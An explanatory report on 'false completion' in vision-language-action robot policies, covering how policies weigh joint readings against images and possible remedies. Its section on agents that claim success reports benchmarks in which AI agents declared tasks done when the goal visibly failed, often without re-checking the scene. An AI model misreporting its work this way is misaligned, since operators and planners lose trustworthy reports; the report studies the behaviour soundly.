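# False completion in vision-language-action robot policies: why proprioception can outweigh visual evidence, and how to measure it

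## How a vision-language-action policy turns images and joint readings into motion

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that drives a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Most VLAs also take in readings from the robot's joints and gripper. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web pictures and text to answer questions about images, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. *VLANeXt Family* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a model called RT-2, and many groups have since published their own versions.

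These policies can behave as if a task were finished when the goal is visibly unmet. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this false completion in *ReViP*. Suppose a robot arm is told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket. The arm grips and lifts the bottle, but the bottle falls on the way. The arm still continues to the basket, opens its empty gripper over it and stops. *ReViP* shows a simulated episode of this kind, in which a policy called π0 keeps to its path with the fallen bottle in plain view. Li, Li and colleagues think this happens because the joint readings outweigh the camera images.

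π0 does not always continue after a failed step as if it had succeeded. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports tests on a real two-armed robot in which π0 missed a green pepper and then reached for it again. In the same tests, another policy, RDT-1B, sometimes failed to put a bowl in place and then poured the ingredients into empty space anyway, which the paper attributes to over-reliance on joint readings. Whether that diagnosis is right depends partly on what each input contains and how the network combines them.

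### One control step

π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence, and Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe it running on several robots. The simplest is the UR5e, a single arm with six joints and a two-finger gripper. At time $t$ the policy receives an observation

$$o_t = [I_t^1, \ldots, I_t^n, \ell_t, q_t].$$

The $I_t$ are images from this robot's two cameras, one on the wrist and one over the arm's shoulder. The instruction is $\ell_t$. The proprioceptive state $q_t$, or state for short, is the robot's readings of itself. On the UR5e, it consists of six joint positions and one gripper value.

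From this observation π0 produces an action chunk, a block of future actions predicted at once:

$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}], \qquad H = 50.$$

Each action $a_t$ is again a set of seven numbers that command the arm and the gripper. Some systems express the arm commands as target joint angles, and others as small changes in the hand's position and orientation. Ordinary motor controllers then carry out the commands.

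The robot executes only the first part of each fifty-action chunk before the policy receives new images and state and predicts another chunk. The UR5e accepts 20 commands a second and runs 16 actions, which takes 0.8 seconds. Robots that accept 50 commands a second run 25 actions, which takes half a second. No new image can alter the movement during that interval. A bottle released 30 centimetres above a table lands in about a quarter of a second, so a drop can begin and end before the policy receives another image.

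π0 can compute a chunk of actions in under a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card, so it could run more often than it does. Black and colleagues tried blending overlapping chunks early on but found that it hurt performance, so they executed each chunk without correction. Predicting actions in chunks tends to raise success rates. When Wu and colleagues changed a simple VLA from predicting one action at a time to predicting eight, its success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 64.4% to 74.6%.

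### Learning from demonstrations

Nobody programs the route to the basket. The policy learns it by behaviour cloning, which means training it to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task many times while a computer logs each observation together with the actions that followed. With the instruction counted as part of $o_t$, the standard objective, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, state it for VLAs in general, amounts to minimising

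$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o_t, A_t) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability (or, for continuous actions, the probability density) that the policy assigns to the chunk the demonstrator produced. The loss falls as that probability rises. It has no term for whether the bottle reached the basket. A policy that predicts the next second of motion well gets a low loss, whichever inputs it used.

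Policies differ in how they represent the actions they predict. The simplest method is regression, in which the network outputs numbers and the loss is their average absolute difference from the recorded actions. Regression can fail where demonstrators disagree. If half of them passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average of their paths hits the obstacle.

Flow matching, which π0 uses, avoids the problem by learning to turn random noise into one plausible chunk. In training, the program draws noise $\epsilon$ and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with a recorded chunk:

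$$A_t^\tau = \tau A_t + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon.$$

The network receives this mixture along with the observation and learns to output the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded chunk:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left\| v_\theta(A_t^\tau, o_t) - (A_t - \epsilon) \right\|^2.$$

To act, π0 starts from pure noise and takes ten steps of size 0.1 along the predicted direction. (Readers who check the original will find the target printed as $\epsilon - A_t$. That has the wrong sign for the paper's own mixing and stepping formulas. In *ReViP*, Li and colleagues let $\tau$ run from the recorded chunk towards the noise, and there $\epsilon - A_t$ is correct.)

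A variant called π0-FAST predicts discrete symbols one after another, much as a language model predicts words, instead of using flow matching. A compression scheme called FAST turns each action chunk into a short string of these symbols.

### What state contains

In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) work with a simulated mobile robot whose state has sixteen numbers: seven for the position and orientation of the hand, seven for those of the wheeled base, and two for the fingers. They point out that state is the only input expressed in the same physical terms as the actions, which helps explain why designers want it. It is also the input the model is least prepared to use, because the underlying vision-language model has been trained on vast numbers of images and sentences before robot training begins, but on no joint readings.

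None of these numbers gives the position of the bottle. When the arm is halfway to the basket, its six joint positions can be the same whether the bottle is in its grip or lying on the table below.

The gripper value is a partial exception. Fingers that close on a bottle stop at the bottle's width, while fingers that close on nothing travel further, so the reading gives indirect evidence of an empty hand. This evidence is weaker for thin objects, which leave little difference between the two readings, and it also depends on whether the robot reports the measured opening or the commanded one. A policy could in principle learn to respond to the unusually narrow grip that follows a drop, but to retrieve the bottle it needs the bottle's new location, which only the images can supply.

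### Where state enters the network

A VLA's main component is a transformer, a network that processes its input as a sequence of tokens. A token may represent a patch of an image, a piece of a word, a joint reading or an action. A mechanism called attention updates each token's internal representation using information from other tokens, and the designer decides which tokens each one can use. The policies most relevant to this report differ in how they handle the robot's state.

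| Policy | Where state enters | How actions come out | Actions per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | nowhere | discrete tokens, one at a time | 1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | language model input, as one extra token | regression, all at once | 8 in simulation, 25 on a two-armed robot |
| π0 | a separate token beside the action tokens | flow matching, 10 steps | 50 |
| π0.5 | the text prompt | flow matching, 10 steps | 50 |
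| GR00T N1 | the action-generating module | flow matching, 4 steps | 16 |

π0 arranges its tokens in three blocks, with images and instruction first, then state, then actions. Tokens can attend to their own block and earlier ones, but not to later ones. The image tokens therefore cannot attend to state, so the same images and instruction produce the same image features regardless of the joint readings. The action tokens can attend to all three blocks. Black and colleagues chose this layout partly to keep the vision-language part working under conditions close to those of its original training. If state outweighs vision in π0 while the robot is running, the weighting must therefore happen after the image features are computed, where the network produces the actions. During training, however, the action loss also adjusts the image side, so the presence of state can still affect which visual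 features the network learns.

π0.5, its successor, rounds each joint reading to one of a fixed set of values and enters it as text in the prompt. Images, instruction and state all draw on one another there, so the representation of the same picture can change with the posture of the arm. This takes up more room than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues fed their sixteen-number state through the same route, it came to about 66 tokens.

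The original OpenVLA does not take joint readings as input. *OpenVLA (2024)* describes a policy that takes a single image and an instruction and outputs seven tokens, three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The paper leaves state input to future work. OpenVLA is therefore a useful comparison, because if it continues to the basket after dropping the object, a state input cannot be the reason. The image does still show the arm's posture, however.

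Kim and colleagues produced OpenVLA-OFT by retraining OpenVLA with a different recipe. A small projection network converts the robot's whole state into a single token, which the language model processes along with the image and word tokens. Two cameras produce 512 image tokens, but the single state token can still strongly influence the output, because the model can learn to give it a large attention weight if doing so improves predictions during training.

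NVIDIA's GR00T N1 has two modules. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a vision-language model that encodes the images and the instruction, and a second transformer that generates the actions. Only the second transformer receives the robot's state, which it processes together with the partly formed actions while attending to the image and text features. As in π0, the image features are computed without joint readings. Later tests mostly use an updated version, GR00T N1.5.

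These policies also differ in size, training data and many other ways, so comparing their scores cannot show which entry point is best. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran controlled comparisons.

### The LIBERO tasks

Much of the evidence on VLAs comes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household-style tasks for a Franka Panda arm. Researchers generally use four suites of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations for each task. LIBERO-Spatial varies the layout, LIBERO-Object varies the objects, LIBERO-Goal varies the goal, and LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10) contains tasks with several steps. A typical instruction is "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket." Researchers usually report the success rate, which is the share of episodes that reach the goal within the step limit.

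Kim and colleagues list average success rates over the four LIBERO suites of 76.5% for OpenVLA, 85.5% for π0-FAST, 94.2% for π0 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT had two cameras and state in that comparison, but it still reached 95.3% with one camera and no state, so a policy can do very well on LIBERO without state. The second camera and the state were added together, so their contributions to the 1.8-point difference can't be separated.

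*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading methods now succeed on LIBERO nearly 100% of the time and that some papers no longer include LIBERO results. But a standard LIBERO episode starts from a prepared scene, and nothing knocks an object out of the gripper partway through. Liu and colleagues therefore collected situations in which policies had already gone wrong, such as a failed grasp that had pushed a bowl out of place, and started policies from there. OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds on 97.6% of the ordinary LIBERO-Spatial tasks, recovered and finished in 15.6% of these cases. GR00T N1.5 fell from 92.0% to 5.7%. Some drop was inevitable because every episode started where some policy had failed, but a drop of more than 80 points means that a near-perfect LIBERO score is almost no guide to what a policy will do after an object falls from the gripper.

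## What false completion is, and how a robot signals that it is done

A robot can miss its goal in many ways, and only some of them count as false completion. Li and colleagues define the term with two yes-or-no values. One of them, $d_t$, equals 1 if the policy declares at time $t$ that it has finished. The other, $G(I_t)$, is a goal predicate: a test of whether the scene in the camera images $I_t$ satisfies the instruction. With $\wedge$ standing for "and", the definition reads

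$$\text{True completion} = [d_t = 1 \wedge G(I_t) = 1], \qquad \text{False completion} = [d_t = 1 \wedge G(I_t) = 0].$$

In the salad dressing example, $d = 0$ and $G = 0$ while the arm carries the bottle towards the basket, as is normal for a task in progress. If the bottle lands in the basket and the arm comes to rest, both values are 1 and the completion is true. If the bottle falls on the way but the arm still comes to rest over the basket, $d = 1$ and $G = 0$, and the completion is false.

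That leaves $d = 0$ and $G = 1$, where the bottle is in the basket but the robot keeps moving. Li and colleagues do not name this case, though it seems to be common. *From Knowing to Doing Precisely* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs that finish a task and then keep making unnecessary movements until they reach the step limit.

The definition fits one part of the dropped-bottle episode badly. After the bottle falls and before the arm stops, the robot moves to the basket with an empty gripper. During this time $d = 0$, because the robot has not declared completion, and $G = 0$. A robot reaching down to retrieve the bottle has the same values. The formula therefore does not yet count the empty-handed movement as a false completion, and it would never count one for a policy that did not come to rest afterwards.

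### A flag that the policy does not output

The main difficulty is $d_t$, because π0 outputs only arm and gripper commands and cannot declare that it is done. Li and colleagues acknowledge this by calling $d_t$ "a conceptual indicator" that reflects a lack of significant change in the actions over time. Someone watching the commands has to infer from this that the policy has finished.

To apply this, the observer must decide how small a change is insignificant and how long the lull must last. The definition settles neither. One way to make it exact would be

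$$d_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \lVert a_s - a_{s-1} \rVert < \varepsilon \quad \text{for each of the last } w \text{ steps } s,$$

but two people who chose different values of $\varepsilon$ and $w$ could watch the same recording and disagree about whether it contains a false completion.

Unchanging commands also have different effects on different robots. If each command is a target joint angle, repeating it holds the arm in place. If each command is a small change in the hand's position, repeating it moves the hand in a straight line at a steady speed, so an observer would look for commands close to zero instead. Watching the arm rather than the commands only partly solves this, because an arm pressing against a cabinet door stays still while its policy is still commanding it to move.

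### Three behaviours under one name

Li and colleagues use "false completion" to describe a policy that continues with the placement after dropping the object, halts prematurely, or wrongly declares success. A single episode can include more than one of these failures, such as when the arm carries an empty gripper to the basket and then halts. But the failures leave different evidence and may have different causes.

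After a failed grasp, the arm either carries on to the basket with an empty hand or goes back to the object. An observer can count both outcomes from the arm's path, without guessing whether the robot has declared the task done. Li and colleagues do this in their main real-robot experiment. They therefore count moving towards the goal as false completion, although their formula requires the robot to have stopped.

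Detecting an early stop requires a rule for when the arm counts as still, with all the difficulties above. An arm can also stop early without having dropped anything. If it freezes halfway to the bottle, it has not met its goal, but it has not behaved as if it were holding anything.

To claim success explicitly, a policy needs an output for it, such as a flag or a sentence. The claim matters most when another program acts on it. In many systems, a planner breaks a long task into steps and hands each one to a VLA, so a false "done" starts the next step before the scene is ready. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compares rules for when the planner should take back control, and reports that a success detector works well with a moderate number of errors, but that too many hurt performance significantly.

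### Does stillness mean "done"?

Treating stillness as a signal that the task is done assumes that a policy has learned to hold still when nothing remains to be done. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption, that a policy holds still when nobody has given it a task. They ran six checkpoints (saved versions of trained policies), including π0.5 and two versions of GR00T N1.7, with an empty instruction from 200 starting scenes each in LIBERO-Goal. They counted a run as a "non-start" if the robot completed no task, its fingers touched nothing and its hand stayed within 5 cm of where it began.

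All six checkpoints moved in every run. Five of them completed some task in the scene in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs, although no one had asked them to. π0.5 had the highest rate and most often put the bowl on the plate. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of runs, but in 198 of the 200 runs the first thing it touched was the stove. All six still moved in every run when the words "if no task is given do not move" were added.

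Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers delete the steps where the robot is stationary. The policy therefore gets no examples where it should wait.

Adding such examples only partly helped. Jang and colleagues retrained a GR00T N1.7 policy three times from different random seeds. In 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with a blank, a vague sentence or random letters, and set the target action to no movement. The three policies completed no tasks and almost never touched anything in 1,800 runs where the instruction was blank, "do something" or "xxx", but their arms drifted. Depending on the input, one policy produced a non-start in 87.5% to 100% of runs, and another in only 1% to 57%.

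The drift was very slow. In the worst condition, the hand in the median run moved at most 8.1 cm from its starting point over 300 steps, or about a quarter of a millimetre per step if the motion was steady. A rule based on individual commands would probably classify the arm as still, while one based on total displacement would classify it as moving.

These experiments concern starting, so they are only indirect evidence about stopping. At the beginning of an episode, the scene resembles the first frames of the demonstrations, and movement followed those frames in every demonstration. When the arm is over the basket with its gripper open, the scene resembles the last frames, after which the demonstrator stopped.

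Training can accidentally teach a policy to stay still at that point. Near the end of a demonstration, too few recorded actions remain to fill a chunk, so some methods repeat the last action until the chunk is full. *Echo* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for demonstrations that end in success, and trains the policy on the repeated actions. For recordings of recoveries, which may end before the task is complete, it leaves the repeats out of training because learning them could make the policy stop too soon. A policy trained on repeated final actions may therefore learn to hold still whenever the arm and most of the scene look as they do at the end of a demonstration, even if the bottle is on the table.

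Stillness is thus a weak sign of "done". A policy that rarely stops can fail constantly without any false completions being counted, while one that freezes for an unrelated reason is wrongly counted as having falsely completed the task. It helps to look first at what the same policy does after it succeeds. If it regularly comes to rest after putting the bottle in the basket, then coming to rest in the same posture without the bottle is reasonable evidence that it is treating the task as finished. Stillness after a failure is very little evidence of this if the policy usually keeps moving after a success.

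### Systems with a stop signal

Some developers avoid the guesswork by adding an output that signals completion. *SEES* (2026) describes a system for long household tasks in a simulated kitchen. A planner divides each task into short steps, a VLA carries them out, and the system must determine when to move to the next step. Its developers add a small network, called a termination head, that takes as input the internal features the VLA uses to produce actions. They train this head while keeping the VLA's weights frozen.

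The head learns from demonstrations in which a particular frame $c$ marks the end of a step. The frames just before and after $c$ look nearly identical, so a target that jumped from 0 to 1 there would draw a sharp line where the images show none. Instead, the target rises in a straight line over 32 frames centred on $c$:

$$y_t = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{t - c + 16}{32}\right)\right).$$

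It equals one half at the marked frame and reaches 1 sixteen frames later. When the robot is running, the head gives a probability of completion for every action in the chunk. Once this probability has been at least 0.95 for three steps in a row, the system declares the step complete, discards the rest of the chunk and begins the next step. In this system $d_t$ has an exact value at every moment.

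The developers checked these declarations against the simulator's record of success in 243 attempts at short steps from 100 runs of two long tasks. For comparison, they used a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, to judge the same attempts from three camera images at the end of each chunk. The simulator determined when the robot moved to the next step, so neither judge could affect the other's input.

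| Judge | False success | Average timing error | First failed step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination head | 3.3% | 10.8 steps | 92.0% |
| Vision-language model | 17.7% | 112.6 steps | 45.0% |

The false-success figures appear to be shares of all 243 attempts, which would mean 8 and 43 attempts. They would be higher as shares of the failed attempts alone. *SEES* concludes only that the head did better in this audit, not that it raises success on long tasks or that vision-language models are poor monitors in general.

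A dropped bottle might be harder for the head to detect than these failures were. The head's training labels come from successful demonstrations, so they contain no example of the usual arm movement with an empty gripper. In a policy built like GR00T N1, the features the head uses also combine images with joint readings, and if the policy gives too much weight to the joint readings, the head may do the same. The audit covered failures that arose in ordinary runs, and nobody knocked objects out of the gripper.

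Zhang and colleagues judge completion from the camera alone. Their framework keeps a collection of images from past successes and compares the current image with each of them, pixel by pixel. The comparison uses the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 for images that match up to brightness and contrast and around 0 for unrelated ones. The framework rescales it to

$$S = \frac{r + 1}{2}$$

and stops the robot when the highest $S$ passes a threshold.

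This uses no joint readings, but it gives a small object very little weight. The images are 224 pixels on each side, or about 50,000 pixels. A bottle that covers 20 by 40 pixels takes up 1.6% of the image, while the table, the basket and the arm fill most of the rest. If the arm ends in its usual posture without the bottle, the image could still correlate strongly with the stored successes.

Zhang and colleagues report that their module, used on its own, raised OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 83.2% to 85.6%, and they attribute the gain to fewer timeouts. This explanation is puzzling because LIBERO evaluations commonly end an episode as soon as the goal is met, in which case movement after success can't lower the success rate. They do not report how often the module stops the robot wrongly.

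Liu, Fan and colleagues build the signal into the policy. Their version of π0.5 produces two extra numbers with each action in a chunk, a stop signal and a failure signal, and the system averages each over the chunk. A low stop signal means the task is still going on. A high stop signal means success if the failure signal is low, and an unrecoverable failure if it is high. The two signals therefore distinguish stopping after success from stopping after failure, which the single value $d_t$ cannot do.

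Liu, Fan and colleagues include recordings of failed runs to teach the policy what failure looks like, but do not train it to imitate the actions in them. They ran 30 trials on each of five real-robot tasks, such as inserting a flower and opening a drawer, and checked whether the policy recognised the outcome within three seconds. It scored between 90% and 100% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. They do not break down the remaining errors in their main results, so it is unclear what share were false successes.

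### Agents that claim success

Explicit claims are easiest to study in robot systems that are not VLAs. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose AI models 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. The model examines camera images, writes and runs short programs that move the arms, and revises them based on the results. It receives no demonstrations or additional training for the tasks. To finish, it calls a function named "done" and states whether it succeeded. A hidden program checks the physical outcome and never reveals it to the model.

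Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of a model and the software that connects it to the robot, with 75 attempts each. The table gives the three most successful combinations and the total for all nine.

| Agent | Goal met: claimed success | Goal met: claimed failure | Goal met: no claim | Goal unmet: claimed success | Goal unmet: claimed failure | Goal unmet: no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
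| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 54 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own software | 36 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| All nine | 173 | 2 | 9 | 74 | 72 | 345 |

When an agent met the goal, it nearly always reported success. When it failed, it usually made no claim, mostly because it had run out of time or tool calls. Agents made a claim in 146 of the 491 failed attempts, and in 74 of those they claimed success. That is just over half of the failures with a claim but only 15% of all failures, so the rate of false success claims depends heavily on whether we count attempts without a claim.

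Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RUIBench*, found far more false claims on a different set of 30 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex did so in 70.9%. In *CodeActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra had claimed success in 3 of 20 failures, or 15%. Twenty failures are a small sample, but a gap this wide suggests that the rate of false claims depends heavily on the tasks and how the agent controls the robot, as well as on the model.

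The failures were often visible in camera images the agent had already received. Bai and colleagues showed the final images to a fresh judge, which for Codex was the same underlying model without the history of the episode. The judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents made most of their false claims (69.7% and 92.1% respectively) without looking at the scene again.

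These agents receive readings from the robot, but they did not learn their movements by behaviour cloning, and the judge's results suggest that many of the errors came from failing to check. Declaring a task done when the images show an unmet goal is therefore not enough to show that joint readings outweighed the images. That explanation needs separate evidence for VLAs, starting with a reason why training would make them favour joint readings.

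## Why training can favour joint readings over images

Behaviour cloning rewards accurate prediction from any input, so a policy can learn to rely on inputs that predict actions well in the demonstrations but mislead it once it controls the robot. Researchers studied this problem in simulated driving and simple control tasks before VLAs existed.

### Cues that come from the demonstrator's own actions

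de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive by watching a human driver. The camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later, so the light predicts the next action well. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network itself has braked, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to learn from the pedestrian and drives better. This is causal confusion: the policy treats an effect of the demonstrator's actions as their cause.

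To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for simulated control tasks and Atari games. These policies either needed many more demonstrations to match the scores of policies without the extra input, or never matched them. In Pong, however, the policy with the extra input predicted unseen demonstrations better than the one without it. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which adding a record of the car's past positions improved predictions on unseen demonstrations but raised collisions from 3.38 to 6.49 and cut the distance driven by almost half. An extra input can therefore reduce prediction error on unseen demonstrations, a common check on training, while making the policy worse at its task.

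Joint readings, like the brake light, reflect actions already taken. The arm is halfway to the basket with its gripper closed because the demonstrator grasped the bottle and began to carry it, but the reason to continue is that the bottle is still in the gripper. In successful demonstrations, this posture and the held bottle always occur together, so the loss does not reveal which one the policy is using.

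Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied policies that repeat their own recent motion. If a demonstrator waits at a red light for many time steps and then drives off, a policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only at the step where the demonstrator sets off. On the road, however, that policy would never leave the light. Wen and colleagues expected this copying when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs.

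In one study, researchers trained policies to imitate experts controlling six simulated bodies, giving each policy the two latest observations. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six cases, the policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the one-legged Hopper, the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the policy as for the expert. The more predictable policies also tended to perform worse, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

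Copying fails when the action has to change, such as just after a bottle falls. π0's situation differs slightly from the one Wen and colleagues describe, because it receives only the current joint readings. A single reading doesn't show how fast the arm is moving, but it does show how far along its usual route the arm is. A policy could learn to continue the route from there, and this shortcut would also fail when the bottle falls.

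*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) disputes the causal diagnosis. It points out that the policies in these experiments observed all the relevant variables, so no hidden common cause was misleading them. It attributes the failures to covariate shift, where the policy meets situations that differ from those in its training data. If a car brakes by mistake, its previous action becomes "brake", so it brakes again and moves further from anything the demonstrator did. Ordinary behaviour cloning would learn the right response if the policy were flexible enough and had unlimited data covering every situation.

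Under either account, the policy is likely to struggle after the robot drops a bottle, but the remedies differ. If the policy has mistaken an effect for a cause, one can identify the misleading input and stop the policy from using it. If the training data are too narrow, adding demonstrations in which someone drops the bottle and retrieves it should help.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, consider the problem unsolved under either name. Apart from having an expert make corrections while the policy runs, which is expensive, each case has needed its own remedy, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one case works in another. Policies can also overuse images. The paper cites VLAs that largely ignore changes to the instruction, which one group attributes to the policy relying on the images over the words.

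### How one input can hold back another

A policy trained on both joint readings and images may not learn equally well from each. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that this can happen in a simple classifier with two inputs, such as a picture and a text, each with its own encoder. The classifier adds the encoders' outputs and chooses one of $K$ classes. An encoder trained alone learns the features of its input and makes mistakes mainly on the few examples where that input is uninformative. When the two encoders train together, the network still fits the training data perfectly, but for each class only one encoder learns its feature properly, while the other stays near its random starting point.

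This happens because learning speeds up as it goes. Let $\Gamma$ measure how strongly an encoder responds to the feature it should learn. Early in training it grows roughly as

$$\Gamma_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t + \eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is of roughly constant size. A small lead therefore becomes a large one. With $q = 3$, equal $A$ and very small steps, an encoder that starts at 0.011 reaches 1 when a rival that started at 0.010 has only reached about 0.1. The leading encoder then removes most of the error, which leaves little to drive further learning in the other.

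Images can still win under the theorem. The outcome depends on the random starting weights as well as the strength of each signal, and even a much weaker input sometimes wins. The theorem also assumes that both encoders start untrained, whereas a VLA's image encoder has already learned from a vast number of pictures. By the same argument, this pretraining should give images a head start over joint readings.

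*Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler explanation, based on the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction training moves each weight. In the paper's classifier of video clips with sound, the sound encoder affects the picture encoder's gradient only through the classifier's remaining error. If the sound already identifies the right class, that error is small and the picture encoder hardly changes. On a set of clips chosen for their sounds, the joint classifier beat classifiers that used sound or pictures alone. But both of its encoders were worse than encoders trained separately, the picture encoder by a wider margin, so a good overall score can hide an undertrained encoder.

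In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026), Lu, Xia and colleagues apply this reasoning to robot policies. Their policy has one branch for images and another for state, which produce features $f_v$ and $f_s$. A further network, the policy head, turns the joined features into actions. Its first layer splits into a state part $\psi_s$ and an image part $\psi_v$, so they write the predicted action as

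$$\hat a = \big(\psi_s(f_s) + \psi_v(f_v)\big)\,W + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ stand for the rest of the head. With squared error, the gradient that reaches the weights $\omega_v$ of the image branch is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \omega_v} = 2(\hat a - a)\cdot\frac{\partial \hat a}{\partial f_v}\cdot\frac{\partial f_v}{\partial \omega_v}.$$

The first factor, the remaining error, is small once state has brought $\hat a$ close to the demonstrated action $a$, so the image branch then changes little, even if it has learned almost nothing about where the objects are. Lu and colleagues think state reduces the error first because its signal is simpler. When a gripper closes, one number in the state goes from 1 towards 0, while the image changes only slightly.

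### An illustration with two weights

A made-up policy with two weights shows the effect. It receives a state signal $s$ and a visual signal $v$, and predicts

$$\hat a = w_s s + w_v v.$$

In the demonstrations $s = a$ and $v = 0.2a$. Either signal is enough to work out the action, but the visual one is five times weaker. The average squared error, halved for convenience, is

$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E[a^2]\,(w_s + 0.2\,w_v - 1)^2.$$

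Any pair of weights with $w_s + 0.2w_v = 1$ fits the demonstrations perfectly. One such pair is $w_s = 0$ and $w_v = 5$, which uses vision alone. Gradient descent from zero does not find it. The gradient for $w_v$ is always 0.2 times the gradient for $w_s$, so $w_v$ stays at a fifth of $w_s$, and training ends at

$$w_s = \frac{1}{1.04} \approx 0.96, \qquad w_v = \frac{0.2}{1.04} \approx 0.19.$$

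Now suppose the state signal still indicates "carry on" ($s = 1$), but the visual signal indicates the opposite ($v = -0.2$). The two-input policy predicts $0.96 - 0.04 \approx 0.92$, so the robot carries on. A policy trained on vision alone would have learned $w_v = 5$ and predicted $-1$. More training on the same demonstrations would not help the two-input policy, because it already fits them without error.

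Demonstrations of the conflict would help. If the data also included cases with $s = 1$, $v = -0.2$ and $a = -1$, only $w_s = 0$ and $w_v = 5$ would fit all the data. Spencer and colleagues have this kind of wider coverage in mind.

The size of the effect depends on the relative strength of the two signals and on the training method. If the visual signal were as strong as the state signal ($v = a$), both weights would end at 0.5 and opposing signals would cancel out. Lu and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradient. In an idealised version of Adam, both weights in the original example would grow at the same speed and stop at about 0.83. The prediction under conflict would then be 0.67, which would still favour carrying on, but less strongly.

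### Swapping policies for ten steps

To find out when images have too little influence, Lu and colleagues used a simulated assembly task in which an arm picks up a part and fits it onto a base. They ran a policy trained on images alone. For ten consecutive time steps, they replaced its actions with the predictions of a second policy, trained on both images and state, for the same observations. They repeated this at different points in the task.

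A swap while the arm was moving forward made little difference. Success fell noticeably when the swap came while the arm had to locate the base or fit the part onto it, moments that Lu and colleagues call motion transitions. They plot these drops without giving figures in the text, and *The state shortcut*, a research notebook, gives them as 7% to 14%, read off the chart. Lu and colleagues conclude that the images have too little influence on the two-input policy when the arm must find its next target.

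The result may also have arisen because fitting a part onto a base probably requires more precision than moving forward, so ten steps from any weaker policy might do more harm during fitting. When Lu and colleagues swapped in a two-input policy trained with their remedy, success changed only slightly. Swapping policies therefore does not itself cause the harm, but the remedied policy is also better overall, so the test does not show why the ordinary two-input policy did worse.

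### Slowing down the state branch

The remedy, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), limits how fast the state branch learns, especially around motion transitions, so that more error remains for the image branch to learn from.

The method first finds where the motion changes in each demonstration. It uses the recorded state to calculate how the hand's position and orientation and the gripper opening change from one time step to the next. A change point detection algorithm then cuts the demonstration into stretches in which the movement at each step points in roughly the same direction as the stretch as a whole, choosing the cuts that give the best overall agreement.

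A change of motion takes several time steps, so marking it with a sharp cut is too crude. Lu and colleagues therefore train an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence in order, to estimate the probability $\rho$ that each time step belongs to a transition. In a task where the arm threads a pin through a hole, $\rho$ rises sharply when the gripper grasps the pin and when the arm switches from vertical movement to rotation.

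While the policy trains, GAP uses $\rho$ to shrink the updates to the state branch's weights $\omega_s$:

$$\omega_s \leftarrow \omega_s - \lambda(1-\rho)\,\eta\,\nabla_{\omega_s}\mathcal L, \qquad \lambda = 0.3.$$

The state branch takes 27% of its normal step when $\rho = 0.1$ and 6% when $\rho = 0.8$, while the image branch always takes its full step. The adjustment applies only to the first 50 of 100 passes through the data. When Lu and colleagues kept it on for 90 passes, success on the assembly task fell from 94% to 72%, so the policy needs to learn from state eventually.

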